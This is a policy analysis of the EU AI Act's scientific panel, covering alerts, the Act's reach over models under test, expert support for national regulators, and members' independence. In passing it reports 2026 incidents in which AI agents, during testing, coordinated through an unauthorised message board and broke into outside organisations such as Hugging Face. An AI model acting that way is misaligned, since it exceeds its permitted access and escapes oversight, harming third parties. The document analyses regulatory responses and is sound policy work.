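The AI Office already knew of the July incidents, so it would have learned nothing new about them from an alert. An alert would have given the Office two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, but even that might have changed little in August. If the panel had sent a complete alert on 10 August, the deadline would have been 24 August, two days before news of the Office's general requests came out.

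The deadline could have made more difference to the questions about the incidents themselves, which seem to have gone out in October or November. An alert in August might have brought them forward by two months, but not necessarily, because the AI Office could have met the deadline with one short request.

The panel would also have gained a guaranteed role in advising on any measures that followed. Members who only suggest questions have no such role, so if the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, it can run them without the panel.

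An alert might also have made the Commission more likely to evaluate the models, because a reasoned text backed by at least 31 experts would have helped it justify the evaluation in court. The open letter calls on the Commission to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

However, an alert would have taken time that the panel could spend on the questions. The panel appears to have had no rules of procedure, many members know little about cybersecurity, and some might have had to recuse themselves if their employers had investigated an incident. The alert would have relied mainly on company statements that the AI Office had already read. Contributing questions was probably the better choice in October, when the main need was for more facts.

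The case for an alert could become stronger once the AI Office has assessed the replies. If they show that European organisations were affected and the Commission does not open proceedings, an alert would force it to make a decision within two weeks. But the panel may not see the replies, so it may not know that an alert is needed.

Alerts would be most valuable for incidents that companies don't report. The May incident was one of these, but the panel had no better source of information than the Commission. It could have alerted the Commission only if someone at OpenAI or RubyGems had told a member, or if a member had noticed the activity independently. Virkkunen expects more incidents like the Hugging Face breach, so a similar case may well arise during the panel's first term.

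### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to models under test, which would affect alerts as well as fines. The argument rests on three parts of the Act.

The first is the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models still in research or development, so the panel might have no power to send an alert about an unreleased one. Article 2 separately exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Recital 97 states that the duties for model providers should apply once a model is on the market, and generally not to a company's own model that it uses purely for internal processes.

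Lawyers saw the difficulty well before the incidents. In April 2025, *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed the Act's application during development among the unresolved issues. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is still no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market", which fit poorly when a model has never been for sale but has interacted with real systems. Lawyers also questioned how far the Commission's powers extend in October, after *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed the requests to the two companies.

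The Commission told Soares that the safety duties for the most capable models cover a model's "entire lifecycle", including the period before release. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. On the day of the special meeting, Virkkunen also said in an interview that the Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models", as quoted in The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

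The Act offers some support for this view. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release. Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission of a model before finishing its training. The Commission also seems to have applied its interpretation already, since the reporting duty must have covered the May incident for OpenAI to have failed to report it.

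The Commission can also argue that the model was not new. Under its guidelines, further training by the same provider is part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI released one version of a model in spring and tested a more heavily trained version in July, the Commission could treat both as one model already on the market. This would bring many internal tests within the Act, because developers often build several releases from one large initial training run. The argument wouldn't apply to a model from an entirely new run.

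According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, the development exemption has an exception: it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. One could argue that a test meets this description if the model breaks into a real company. But the exception was written for planned trials of AI systems, and a developer that meant to keep its test closed would say it never started one.

The legal position thus depends mainly on the status of the model in the test:

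| Model in the test | Do the safety duties apply? | Could the panel send an alert? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A systemic-risk model already on the EU market | Yes, although the company may argue that the test itself was exempt research | Yes |
| A further-trained version of such a model | Yes under the Commission's guidelines, but a court might disagree | Probably |
| A new model due for release | Yes according to the Commission; legal experts disagree | Uncertain until release |
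| A model the company uses only internally | Probably not, unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights | Probably not |

The Commission's position is reasonable for a model that the company later sells, because decisions during development affect the product's safety, and a regulator that had to wait for the release could do little about a danger that arose earlier. The position is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. The word "lifecycle" doesn't solve this problem, because the Act has to apply to a model before the model's whole lifecycle can matter.

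This leaves a gap that could grow, because companies can use their most capable models internally for months, including for AI research, and an unreleased model can still attack an outside organisation. Recital 97 gives the Commission one possible basis for applying the Act to such models, because its exception for internal use applies only if the use does not affect people's rights. The exception might not cover a model that breaks into a system containing personal data. But a recital only guides interpretation, and the Commission would still have to explain why the model meets the Act's definition.

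### Duties without suitable remedies

Even if the Act covers a model under test, some of the Commission's strongest powers are of little use against it, because the Commission can't withdraw a model that isn't on the market. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, evaluate them and require mitigation. When he mentioned restricting or recalling models, he referred to those "placed on the EU market". Benifei wants the Commission to give the AI Office more political backing, resources and expertise.

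Fines are a more realistic option. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would let the Commission target the company's conduct without having to remove anything from the market.

Timing also complicates enforcement, because the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened before the Commission could fine model providers, even though the providers' duties already applied. The companies would probably argue that the Commission can't punish them for conduct that predates its power to fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's safeguards were still inadequate after that power took effect.

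Requiring companies to change how they run tests would do more to prevent another incident. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which measures they could demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. Pandit also recommended checking whether companies keep their promises under the code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

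Without issuing an alert, the panel could advise the AI Office on what a secure test environment requires, which tests justify internet access, and how quickly a company should notice that a model has gone beyond its limits. The AI Office could use that advice when it judges the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies could apply it to unreleased models even while lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such models.

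## Support for national authorities

Panel members can also help national regulators, which supervise most AI products on the EU market. A regulator in a small country may have only a few people to investigate software that runs on one of the most advanced AI models. The panel offers specialists whom such a regulator would struggle to hire.

### Two legal routes to the same experts

Article 68(3), as reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, lists support for market surveillance authorities "at their request" among the panel's tasks. Article 69, in the unofficial online edition *EU AI Act*, lets member states call on the panel's experts when enforcing the Act. Article 69 is broader because any part of the state could in principle ask for help, and the work need not be market surveillance. For example, a ministry could arguably ask for help supervising the private bodies that certify high-risk systems.

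The European Commission's Implementing Regulation sets out a procedure only for requests for support made by market surveillance authorities. It separately lists requests from member states among those the secretariat must process, but has no further rules for them. One recital treats the two routes as the same. A government that wants help would therefore do best to apply through its market surveillance authority.

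The panel also has a role in two cross-border procedures. One is the joint investigation under Article 74(11), in which authorities from different member states, with or without the Commission, examine a type of high-risk system that presents a serious risk in at least two countries. Panel members could design one set of tests for all the authorities, so that results from Spain and Poland, for example, are comparable.

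The Union safeguard procedure in Article 81 settles disputes over national measures. If one country restricts an AI system and another objects in time, or the Commission thinks the restriction breaks EU law, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, the other countries must take similar steps. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw the restriction. The panel helps the AI Office with its part in this procedure, for instance by checking the technical evidence for the restriction.

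The same experts could therefore help an authority build its case and later advise the Commission on whether that case was sound. The Commission has to consider conflicts of interest when it appoints members to a task, so it should choose different people for the second task. That may be hard when only four or five members know the subject well.

### How an authority asks for help

Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation sets out the steps:

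1. The authority sends the AI Office a request that states its purpose and shows why the panel's help is necessary and proportionate. The request must concern market surveillance under the AI Act.
2. The AI Office assesses the request. It must also consider how much capacity the panel has and whether all member states can get effective access to the experts.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete request to accept or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give reasons.
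4. If it accepts, the Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

As with alerts, a request counts as incomplete while the AI Office waits for an answer to a question. Missing the two-week deadline carries no penalty, and silence doesn't count as approval. Article 14 also sets no deadline for appointing the experts or for their advice, although the panel's rules of procedure should eventually include timelines for its tasks.

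Once the AI Office accepts a request, the Commission has to appoint a rapporteur, which is usually optional for other tasks. With the support of 20 members, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a model's provider. In a national case, the panel can therefore seek information through a route that members preparing their own alert don't have.

### An invented case: hiring software in Malta

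The main duties for high-risk hiring software apply from 2 December 2027, under the European Union's Digital Omnibus. Software already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Suppose a Maltese company launches a program in January 2028 that uses an unrelated American provider's language model to rank job applicants. By April, several applicants over 50 have complained that they never get an interview.

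Malta's authority has four people working on the case, none of whom has tested a language model before. They give the program 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the year the applicant graduated. The program ranks the younger applicant higher in 700 pairs. If age made no difference, it would do so in about 500. The company blames the model, and the model's provider blames the way the company uses it.

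A request for "advice on AI in recruitment" would probably fail, because it doesn't show why the authority needs the panel. The authority would have a better chance if it asked whether the age gap comes from the model or from the company's software, and explained that its own staff can't tell. The rapporteur might suggest running the same CVs through two more set-ups, with these results:

| Set-up | Younger applicant ranked higher |
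| --- | --- |
| The company's program | 70% |
| The same model, with a plain instruction to rank by skills | 52% |
| Another provider's model, with the company's instruction | 68% |

With 1,000 pairs, 52% is close enough to half to be chance. The gap appears with both models when they receive the company's instruction, which asks for "digital natives", so the instruction is the likely cause.

The experts can explain this, but they can't decide the case:

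| What the panel could tell the authority | What only the authority may decide |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the CV test was sound | Whether the evidence proves a breach of the Act |
| That the company's instruction probably caused the gap | Whether the company is legally responsible |
| Which tests would have revealed the problem before launch | Whether the company's own testing met its legal duties |
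| Whether a new instruction would close the gap | Whether to order a correction, withdraw the program or impose a fine |

The company could challenge the authority's decisions in a national court. The authority may reject the panel's advice. The authority chooses the question, but it can't tell the experts what to conclude, because the Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone. An equality body or a court would separately consider whether the rejected applicants suffered unlawful discrimination. The Omnibus lets equality bodies obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority.

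If the gap had come from the model instead, the authority could still have made the company fix its program. Only the Commission can act against the model's provider, but the authority could have passed the evidence to the AI Office, and the panel could have considered issuing an alert.

The authority might also need documents about the model. Article 75(3) allows it to request them from the AI Office if it has tried everything else and can't finish its investigation without them. This is better for the authority than a request by the rapporteur, because only the rapporteur and contributors could read the reply to the rapporteur's request. The panel could then help the authority understand the documents.

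The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions "without undue delay", and the listed exceptions don't cover open investigations. A company under investigation could in theory read the panel's advice before the national authority had finished its work. However, the Act's general confidentiality rules protect investigations, so the secretariat could probably delay publication until the case closed.

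### Who pays the experts

Article 69 originally required the Commission to set the fees for member states in the Implementing Regulation, taking into account cost-effectiveness and access for all countries. The regulation the Commission adopted in March 2025 contains no fee scale. The European Union simplified the rule in the Omnibus, and member states may now have to pay the same rate that the Commission pays the experts.

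Neither law gives a figure for the rate. At a hypothetical €500 a day, three experts who each spent ten days on the Maltese case would cost €15,000. That is probably less than a consultancy would charge, but still a noticeable expense for a small authority. The Commission reimburses travel for panel activities, within its budget.

The new text no longer mentions access for all countries, which weakens the case for charging small countries a lower rate. The Commission could still waive the fee, because member states only "may" have to pay.

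It is also unclear who pays the experts if the member state doesn't. They are entitled to payment only for tasks the AI Office requests, and here the request comes from a national authority. The Commission could solve this by treating every request it accepts as its own. It should settle this before the first case, since few experts will want to spend ten days on a foreign investigation without knowing whether they will be paid.

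### What the Omnibus does to demand

Moving supervision to the AI Office will probably reduce the number of requests from national authorities. The office now supervises products such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities still supervise such systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, among other areas. They also supervise most outside businesses that use these products, such as an employer that screens applicants with ChatGPT.

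National authorities may need the panel more for the cases that stay with them. When one company builds on another's model, as in the Maltese example, the authority has to work out which company caused a problem, and the product's maker may know little about the model. So the panel may get fewer requests, but they will probably be harder on average.

The AI Office will replace some of the lost demand. The panel's tasks cover general-purpose AI systems as well as models, so the office can ask it for help with the products it has taken over. The Omnibus also allows the office to appoint other outside experts and auditors for these products instead, or to borrow specialists from national authorities if those authorities agree.

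The later start for high-risk duties pushes much of the remaining demand into 2028, close to the end of the panel's first term, but one new rule could produce requests much sooner. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems whose makers never intended this use, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

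An authority that investigates an image app would have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A recital refers to the state of the art and mentions measures such as filters, training a model to refuse, and detecting misuse. Technical safeguards were one of the eight fields in the European Commission's (2025) call for experts, so the panel should be well placed to help. The panel may be less useful on questions about recruitment, because the call focused on general-purpose AI rather than particular industries.

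### No known requests so far

As of early December 2026, no national authority appears to have publicly reported asking for the panel's help. The European Commission's page on the panel mentions the panel's role in market surveillance, but it doesn't mention any requests or explain how an authority can apply for help. The Commission's account of the November meeting covers only work for the AI Office. An authority could have asked privately, since nobody has to publish requests.

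The lack of requests isn't surprising. The panel is only six months old, and some countries have been slow to set up their authorities. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland supported further discussion of a German proposal to extend the deadline for setting them up. According to the European Commission, member states were still discussing the appointment of market surveillance authorities at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November. The panel's chair presented its work at the same meeting, so governments know about the panel.

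### Should the AI Office decide who gets help?

Member states' access to the experts has to be rationed. If each of the 27 member states made two successful requests a year, the Commission would have to fill 162 places as rapporteur or contributor. That is almost three for every panel member, in addition to the members' work for the AI Office.

As the single gatekeeper for requests, the AI Office can share the experts' time more fairly than a first-come, first-served system would. Under such a system, large authorities could use up most of it because they have more staff to write requests. The AI Office can give priority to a country that has had no help or to an authority without its own technical staff. It can also notice when several countries are investigating the same product and suggest that they work together.

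National authorities compete with the AI Office for the experts' time. An authority must show that it needs the experts, but the office's own tasks don't go through Article 14. In a busy period, the office could fill the panel's time with its own work and then refuse a national request for lack of capacity. It would have to give reasons, but the Implementing Regulation provides no appeal.

The AI Office could also have an interest in the case. If an authority suspects a product that the office supervises and wants the office to act, it must give "well-founded and sufficient reasons", and it might ask the panel to help establish them. The office would then decide whether the authority gets expert help with a request addressed to the office itself. The authority would find a refusal hard to trust, even if it was reasonable.

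The AI Office controls access to the panel, but this is a limited threat to national independence. An authority that is refused access can continue its investigation and hire a university team without asking the Office. But the cost is hardest for small authorities to bear, and they need the panel most.

The AI Office should still decide which requests from national authorities go to the panel, but its decisions should face more scrutiny. It already has to report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for information from providers, and it could also report on national authorities' requests, including how many it refused and why. The Commission could also reserve perhaps a fifth of the experts' time for national cases and release whatever the authorities don't use. Neither step would require a change in the law, and both would be easier to agree on now, before the Office has refused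 any country's request.

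## Independence from AI companies and from the Commission

An AI company could influence a panel member through a job, a grant or shares. The Commission could also influence members, because it chooses them, gives them work and receives their advice. The AI Act makes independence from providers a condition of membership, but its main protection against the Commission's influence is a general rule in Article 68(4) that members must not seek or take instructions from anyone.

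### The legal test for ties to companies

Article 68 requires members to be independent of "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". Article 10 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation specifies that, throughout the two-year term, a member must not be employed by a provider or have a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

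That last phrase may explain why the rule bans all such jobs and contracts, or it may limit the ban to those that could affect a member's judgement. The European Commission's call for applicants left the phrase out and banned every job and contract with a provider from the time of application.

Nobody could apply a complete ban literally. A professor who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI. A university that develops a chatbot and offers it to students under its own name is probably the provider of an AI system, so its whole staff would be ineligible. The narrower ban is more workable, and the Commission probably applies it, given that most members work in academia. But the regulation leaves the AI Office to decide which contracts could affect a member and gives it no criteria.

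The October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). Work for a think tank, or for copyright holders in dispute with AI companies, therefore doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. Bertuzzi also listed conflicts of interest in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (2025) among the sensitive matters on which the final text differed significantly from the draft.

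The test has no waiting period, so someone could leave an AI company the day before applying and join another the day after the term ends. It also covers the member but not the member's employer, which matters a great deal for people who test models professionally.

### What members have to declare

Ties that pass the test can still create a conflict of interest, so every applicant had to fill in a declaration form. Its main questions are about organisations "with an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel", which can include non-profits and public bodies as well as companies.

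| Subject | What members must declare | What the question doesn't cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation in the past five years | Older jobs |
| Decision-making | Part in an organisation's internal decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body, in the past five years | Advisory bodies where the member had no vote |
| Research support | Grants, fellowships, sponsorship and non-monetary help in the past five years, for the member or their research institution | The amount |
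| Investments | Current holdings of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of the votes | Smaller holdings, even in several AI companies |
| Intellectual property | Patents and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Rights the work wouldn't affect |
| Public positions | Expert opinions given for an organisation in a regulatory, legislative or court process, and posts that involved defending an opinion in the field | Opinions expressed purely as a private person |
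| Close family | Known interests of a spouse or registered partner, children and parents | Siblings and unregistered partners |

A final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine the member's independence, so a conscientious member would still declare some of the ties in the last column.

The question about research support is broad and covers non-monetary help, which would include free computing time or access to a model before its release. It also covers the member's institution, so a philosopher may have to declare a company's grant to the engineering department. Many academics at large universities would have to answer yes, which makes a yes less informative. Without a field for the amount, €5,000 of free computing could look the same as a grant of €5 million.

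Commission staff review each applicant's declaration of interests, and the AI Office also checks public information such as publications. An interest counts as a conflict only if it may compromise the person's independence, or if others could reasonably think so. The Commission can then reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

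The European Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies in a single file. The rules don't require it to publish the restrictions, so a reader may learn that a company funds a member's laboratory but not whether that member can vote on an alert about the company. The declarations stay online only while the member serves, and the Commission promises to keep them out of search results. This protects relatives whose interests appear in the forms, but will make old declarations harder to check against a former member's next job.

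### Former employees with shares

The panel includes people with experience in frontier AI and industry, according to the European Commission's announcement of the appointments. Suppose one member is an engineer who left a frontier AI company in 2024 and kept shares worth €400,000. The engineer must declare both the job and the shares. But owning shares isn't employment, and it isn't clearly a contractual relationship with the company, so the engineer could pass the independence test.

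Other remaining ties to the former employer could be more of a problem. Unexercised share options are a contractual promise by the company. If the engineer also signed an agreement not to criticise the company, that agreement could affect their judgement, and the AI Office should treat it as a reason for exclusion.

The engineer should stay out of a vote on an alert about the former employer. A vote about a rival is almost as awkward, because an alert that damages the rival could raise the value of the engineer's shares. Stepping aside from both would leave the engineer with little to do on individual models. Selling the shares would remove most of the conflict of interest, but the rules don't require it, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

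Excluding the engineer altogether would also deprive the panel of knowledge that comes from working on a release, such as which tests tend to get cut short when the schedule slips. Few academics could learn that from published reports.

### Evaluators who depend on access

At least one panel member, Hjalmar Wijk, investigated one of the 2026 incidents. Wijk works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names Wijk, METR's Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as the researchers who conducted an outside analysis of the attack on Hugging Face.

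The three spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's summary, which beSpacific reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They mainly studied 7 to 13 July, when OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their 91-page analysis appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report.

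METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes. METR isn't a provider, and if it signed the access agreement, the contract is with METR rather than Wijk, so the legal test would not apply. The test might apply if the investigators also signed personal confidentiality agreements with OpenAI. The AI Office would then have to decide whether those agreements could affect Wijk's independence.

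Dependence on access is a bigger concern than money, because an organisation that tests unreleased models can't do its job if the companies stop giving it access. METR disclosed the redaction terms for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* and reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader on the report's LessWrong page therefore went too far in arguing that it could not count as independent because OpenAI could redact it, refuse future access or withdraw free use of its models.

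In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Anthropic could redact only non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. So access has not stopped METR from disagreeing with a company in public, but it could still affect less visible choices, such as which questions evaluators pursue.

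Wijk probably knows more about the Hugging Face attack than anyone else on the panel, so excluding Wijk from the questions to OpenAI would waste that knowledge. Voting on an alert would be different, because the alert might rely on Wijk's own findings. METR also has a reputation to protect, since its president discussed the incident before a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Wijk could sensibly explain the evidence and leave the vote to others. The European Commission's account of the November meeting doesn't name the members who worked on the questions or mention anyone stepping aside.

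Other members may face the same problem. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists panel member Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models.

The AI Office is already developing a broader standard for outside evaluators of systemic-risk models. At a workshop in July 2026, it proposed scoring them on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free of a provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposal may still change, but the Office could use similar scores to decide consistently when a panel member's employer is too close to a company.

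### Professors with grants or start-ups

If a frontier AI company gives a professor's department €2 million for research, the contract is normally between the company and the university, so the professor passes the test and only has to declare the grant. But a contract paying a professor €500 a month to advise a small firm that sells software for detecting crop diseases would disqualify that professor under the wording of the call, because the firm is a provider of an AI system.

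The larger grant is far more likely to affect someone's judgement of a frontier model. The first professor may need it renewed to keep paying doctoral students, while the crop firm has no stake in the panel's main work. The Commission can correct for this only by using its discretion to exclude the first professor from work on the donor's models and to decide that the crop firm's contract couldn't affect the second professor's independence.

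Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation should be read to cover a professor who owns 30% of an AI start-up, even if the professor has no salary or contract there. Article 68 of the Act requires independence from any provider, which a part-owner doesn't have, and the Implementing Regulation can't weaken that condition.

### Funders with views on AI risk

Some members work for organisations that have taken a public position on the dangers of AI. In a one-sentence statement, Mantas Mazeika's employer, CAIS, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A company accused of ignoring such a risk might complain that a CAIS researcher had already made up their mind.

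The statement is weak evidence of hostility to AI companies, since the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio. A strong opinion also isn't a financial interest. A researcher who thinks a risk is serious doesn't usually profit if it turns out to be, although an organisation may find it easier to raise money when people are worried. Excluding everyone with a firm view would remove many of the people who have studied these risks longest. It makes more sense to appoint people who disagree, because supporters of an alert then need to convince some members who started with a different view to get a majority.

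A funder may also have connections to a company. Panel member Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, holds a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, according to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). The programme's co-chairs are Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Schmidt Sciences is not an AI provider, so the legal test doesn't apply, but members must still declare fellowships. The connection alone doesn't show any influence on Gleave's work.

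The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has faced criticism over this kind of tie. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed AI companies it assessed. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* argued for an itemised disclosure from each member, though it did not consider the ties proof of capture. The EU already publishes individual declarations, and adding the amounts would make them much more useful.

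### Does frontier expertise require industry ties?

The usual argument for lenient independence rules is that companies build the frontier models, so the people who understand these models best work for or with those companies. On this view, a panel without industry ties would be independent but would lack the best experts. Zenner made a moderate version of this argument before the Commission chose the members, writing that the best people in AI often have contact with industry through research grants, policy work or contracts for red teaming (adversarial testing). He considered this acceptable if the panel also had a decent number of members without such ties and was impartial as a group.

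Companies build most of the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to industry, up from 60% a year earlier. Company staff are also best placed to observe how unreleased models behave, as the 2026 incidents showed.

People outside AI companies may also be able to judge the risks. The same Stanford report found that academia was still the leading source of highly cited AI research. Much of the panel's work also needs knowledge that isn't confined to AI companies, such as how a pathogen spreads or how hospitals protect their computers. METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests that outsiders mainly lack access, since METR could form its own judgement once the company had shared non-public data. The Commission has legal powers to obtain the same kind of access for the panel's experts, without depending on a company's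 goodwill.

METR is also awkward evidence for strict rules, because its staff gained much of their experience by working with companies. A rule against all such contact would have kept them off the panel. So the argument is reasonably convincing when applied to evaluators of frontier models and former laboratory staff, but much less so when applied to the rest of the panel.

In its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that conflicts of interest must be eliminated rather than managed. It thought the Commission could easily find excellent academics without conflicts, since the EU and its member states fund so many academics. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the advisory forum instead.

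This may not be easy. In the same letter, ICCL argues that AI companies have spent years capturing academia, and quotes a US official who found truly neutral academic experts increasingly rare across many fields. If the same is true of AI, a strict rule would exclude many professors along with the former laboratory staff. ICCL cites research including *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla that compares the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. Industry money can affect which questions researchers choose even if their results are honest. That is a good reason to examine grants carefully, but it doesn't show that a particular grant holder is biased.

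Hundreds of people applied for the panel's 60 seats, so the Commission had some room to be strict about industry ties. Outsiders can't tell how much room, because the Commission hasn't published how many qualified applicants had no such ties, or how many of those had the required nationality and specialism. Publishing those two numbers before the next selection would give both sides of the debate better evidence.

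### Do disclosure and recusal suffice?

Supporters of lenient rules can reply that the Commission doesn't need to exclude people with ties, because it can publish the ties and keep members away from decisions that affect their interests. A single biased member also has little influence on a vote of 60 people.

This works well for a conflict that involves one company and one decision, but less well for general advice. Suppose the panel recommends which cyber benchmarks should count when the Commission considers designating a model. Every large provider has an interest in the recommendation, so a member with a grant from any of them could have a conflict. If the Commission excluded all those members, it might lose most of its specialists.

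Recusal can help a company in a vote on an alert, because members who recuse themselves still count towards the total. If a company funded the institutions of 30 members and all of them had to recuse themselves, no alert about its models could pass, even if the funding hadn't influenced anyone's opinion. The Commission could prevent this by amending the Implementing Regulation so that recused members don't count towards the total.

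The teams of three that write the advice on individual tasks need stricter rules than the full panel, because one biased person can influence a group of three much more than a group of 60. The Commission could reasonably exclude from these teams anyone with a current financial tie to the company concerned, including through their employer.

ICCL warned that AI companies could successfully challenge decisions if the panel weren't objectively impartial, citing a March 2024 judgment in a pharmaceuticals case. An alert has no binding effect, so a company would probably challenge a later designation or fine instead. Its argument would be stronger if panel members who held shares in a competitor had helped to prepare the decision.

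For ordinary members, disclosure and recusal are probably enough, provided the public can check that they happen. After each vote or opinion, the Commission could publish a short note listing who recused themselves and why. Publishing the note would take little work and reveal no trade secrets.

### How much control the Commission has over members

The Commission selects the members, formally appoints the chair, chooses the rapporteurs and pays for the tasks the AI Office requests. A recital of the Implementing Regulation says the chair and the secretariat should appoint rapporteurs together, but the binding article gives the decision to the Commission, which only has to consult the chair.

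It also decides whether members get a second term. The rules contain no criteria for renewal and give the panel no say, so a member who hopes to continue after June 2028 has a reason not to annoy the AI Office. A single four-year term would remove that incentive, but the panel would lose all its experienced members when the term ended.

The Commission can dismiss members who no longer meet the rules on independence or confidentiality. The call for applicants also allows it to dismiss members "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to the discussions. The regulation's article on dismissal does not include this ground, which is vague enough to cause trouble if the Commission ever used it against a critic. Neither text provides for a hearing, a vote by the panel or an appeal. A dismissed member could try to challenge the decision in the EU courts, but that could take longer than the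 rest of their term.

The unclear test for company ties adds to this power. If a member leads an unwelcome alert, the AI Office could reconsider whether a company contract it had already accepted for a year "could affect" the member's independence. Even if no official would do this, a member with several industry ties might become more cautious. Clear criteria would therefore protect members from the Commission as well as the public from conflicts of interest.

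Control over recusals could matter most when a vote is close. The secretariat, which includes AI Office staff, manages conflicts of interest, and the Commission can require members to abstain. If 32 members support an alert, excluding two of them would stop it. The AI Office, which has to respond to the alert, would then have helped decide who could vote on it. The rules of procedure should set out how to handle this, but they also need the secretariat's agreement.

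Research funding can also make experts dependent on the Commission. ICCL treats public research funding as a sign that academics are free of industry influence, but some of that funding comes from the Commission, and a professor who avoids company grants may need EU grants instead. The declaration form seems to cover EU grants, because its definition of a "body" includes governmental organisations. But the legal test concerns only AI providers, so Commission funding would not disqualify anyone, whatever the amount.

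### What protects members from the Commission

Members may not take instructions from officials, governments or their own employers. For example, the AI Office can ask a rapporteur to assess a model's cyber abilities, but the rapporteur must ignore any request to find the model safe. Members serve in a personal capacity and can't delegate their responsibilities, so a university or ministry can't send someone else to represent it.

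The ban on taking instructions is written as a duty of the members, so an official who gives improper instructions doesn't clearly break it. A member under pressure could refuse and tell the chair, but the Act provides no separate complaints procedure.

The right to start work without permission gives stronger protection. It covers other panel tasks as well as alerts, so members could write advice on the compute threshold even if the AI Office would prefer not to discuss it. Under the regulation, they don't have to wait for the AI Office's agreement, although the Commission describes the panel's future topics as "for discussion with the AI Office". If members wrote an opinion on a general subject on their own initiative, it would be hard to suppress, because the secretariat normally has to publish the panel's opinions.

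Members' outside careers also support their independence. Few are likely to need the panel's fees, and a well-known researcher who resigned in protest would attract attention even without revealing anything confidential. Prominent members therefore have more freedom than junior ones, who may value the position more and have more to lose from a dispute with a major research funder.

The Commission has fair reasons to keep some control. It is legally responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and its decisions can cost companies a great deal of money. Someone also has to check members' interests, and fellow members might be too lenient. But the AI Office doesn't have to make every decision about those interests. The Joint Research Centre could rule on recusals whenever members vote on an alert. It is also part of the Commission, but it has no enforcement role, so it wouldn't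 have to act on the result.

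## What expert committees at EFSA, EMA and ECHA can do

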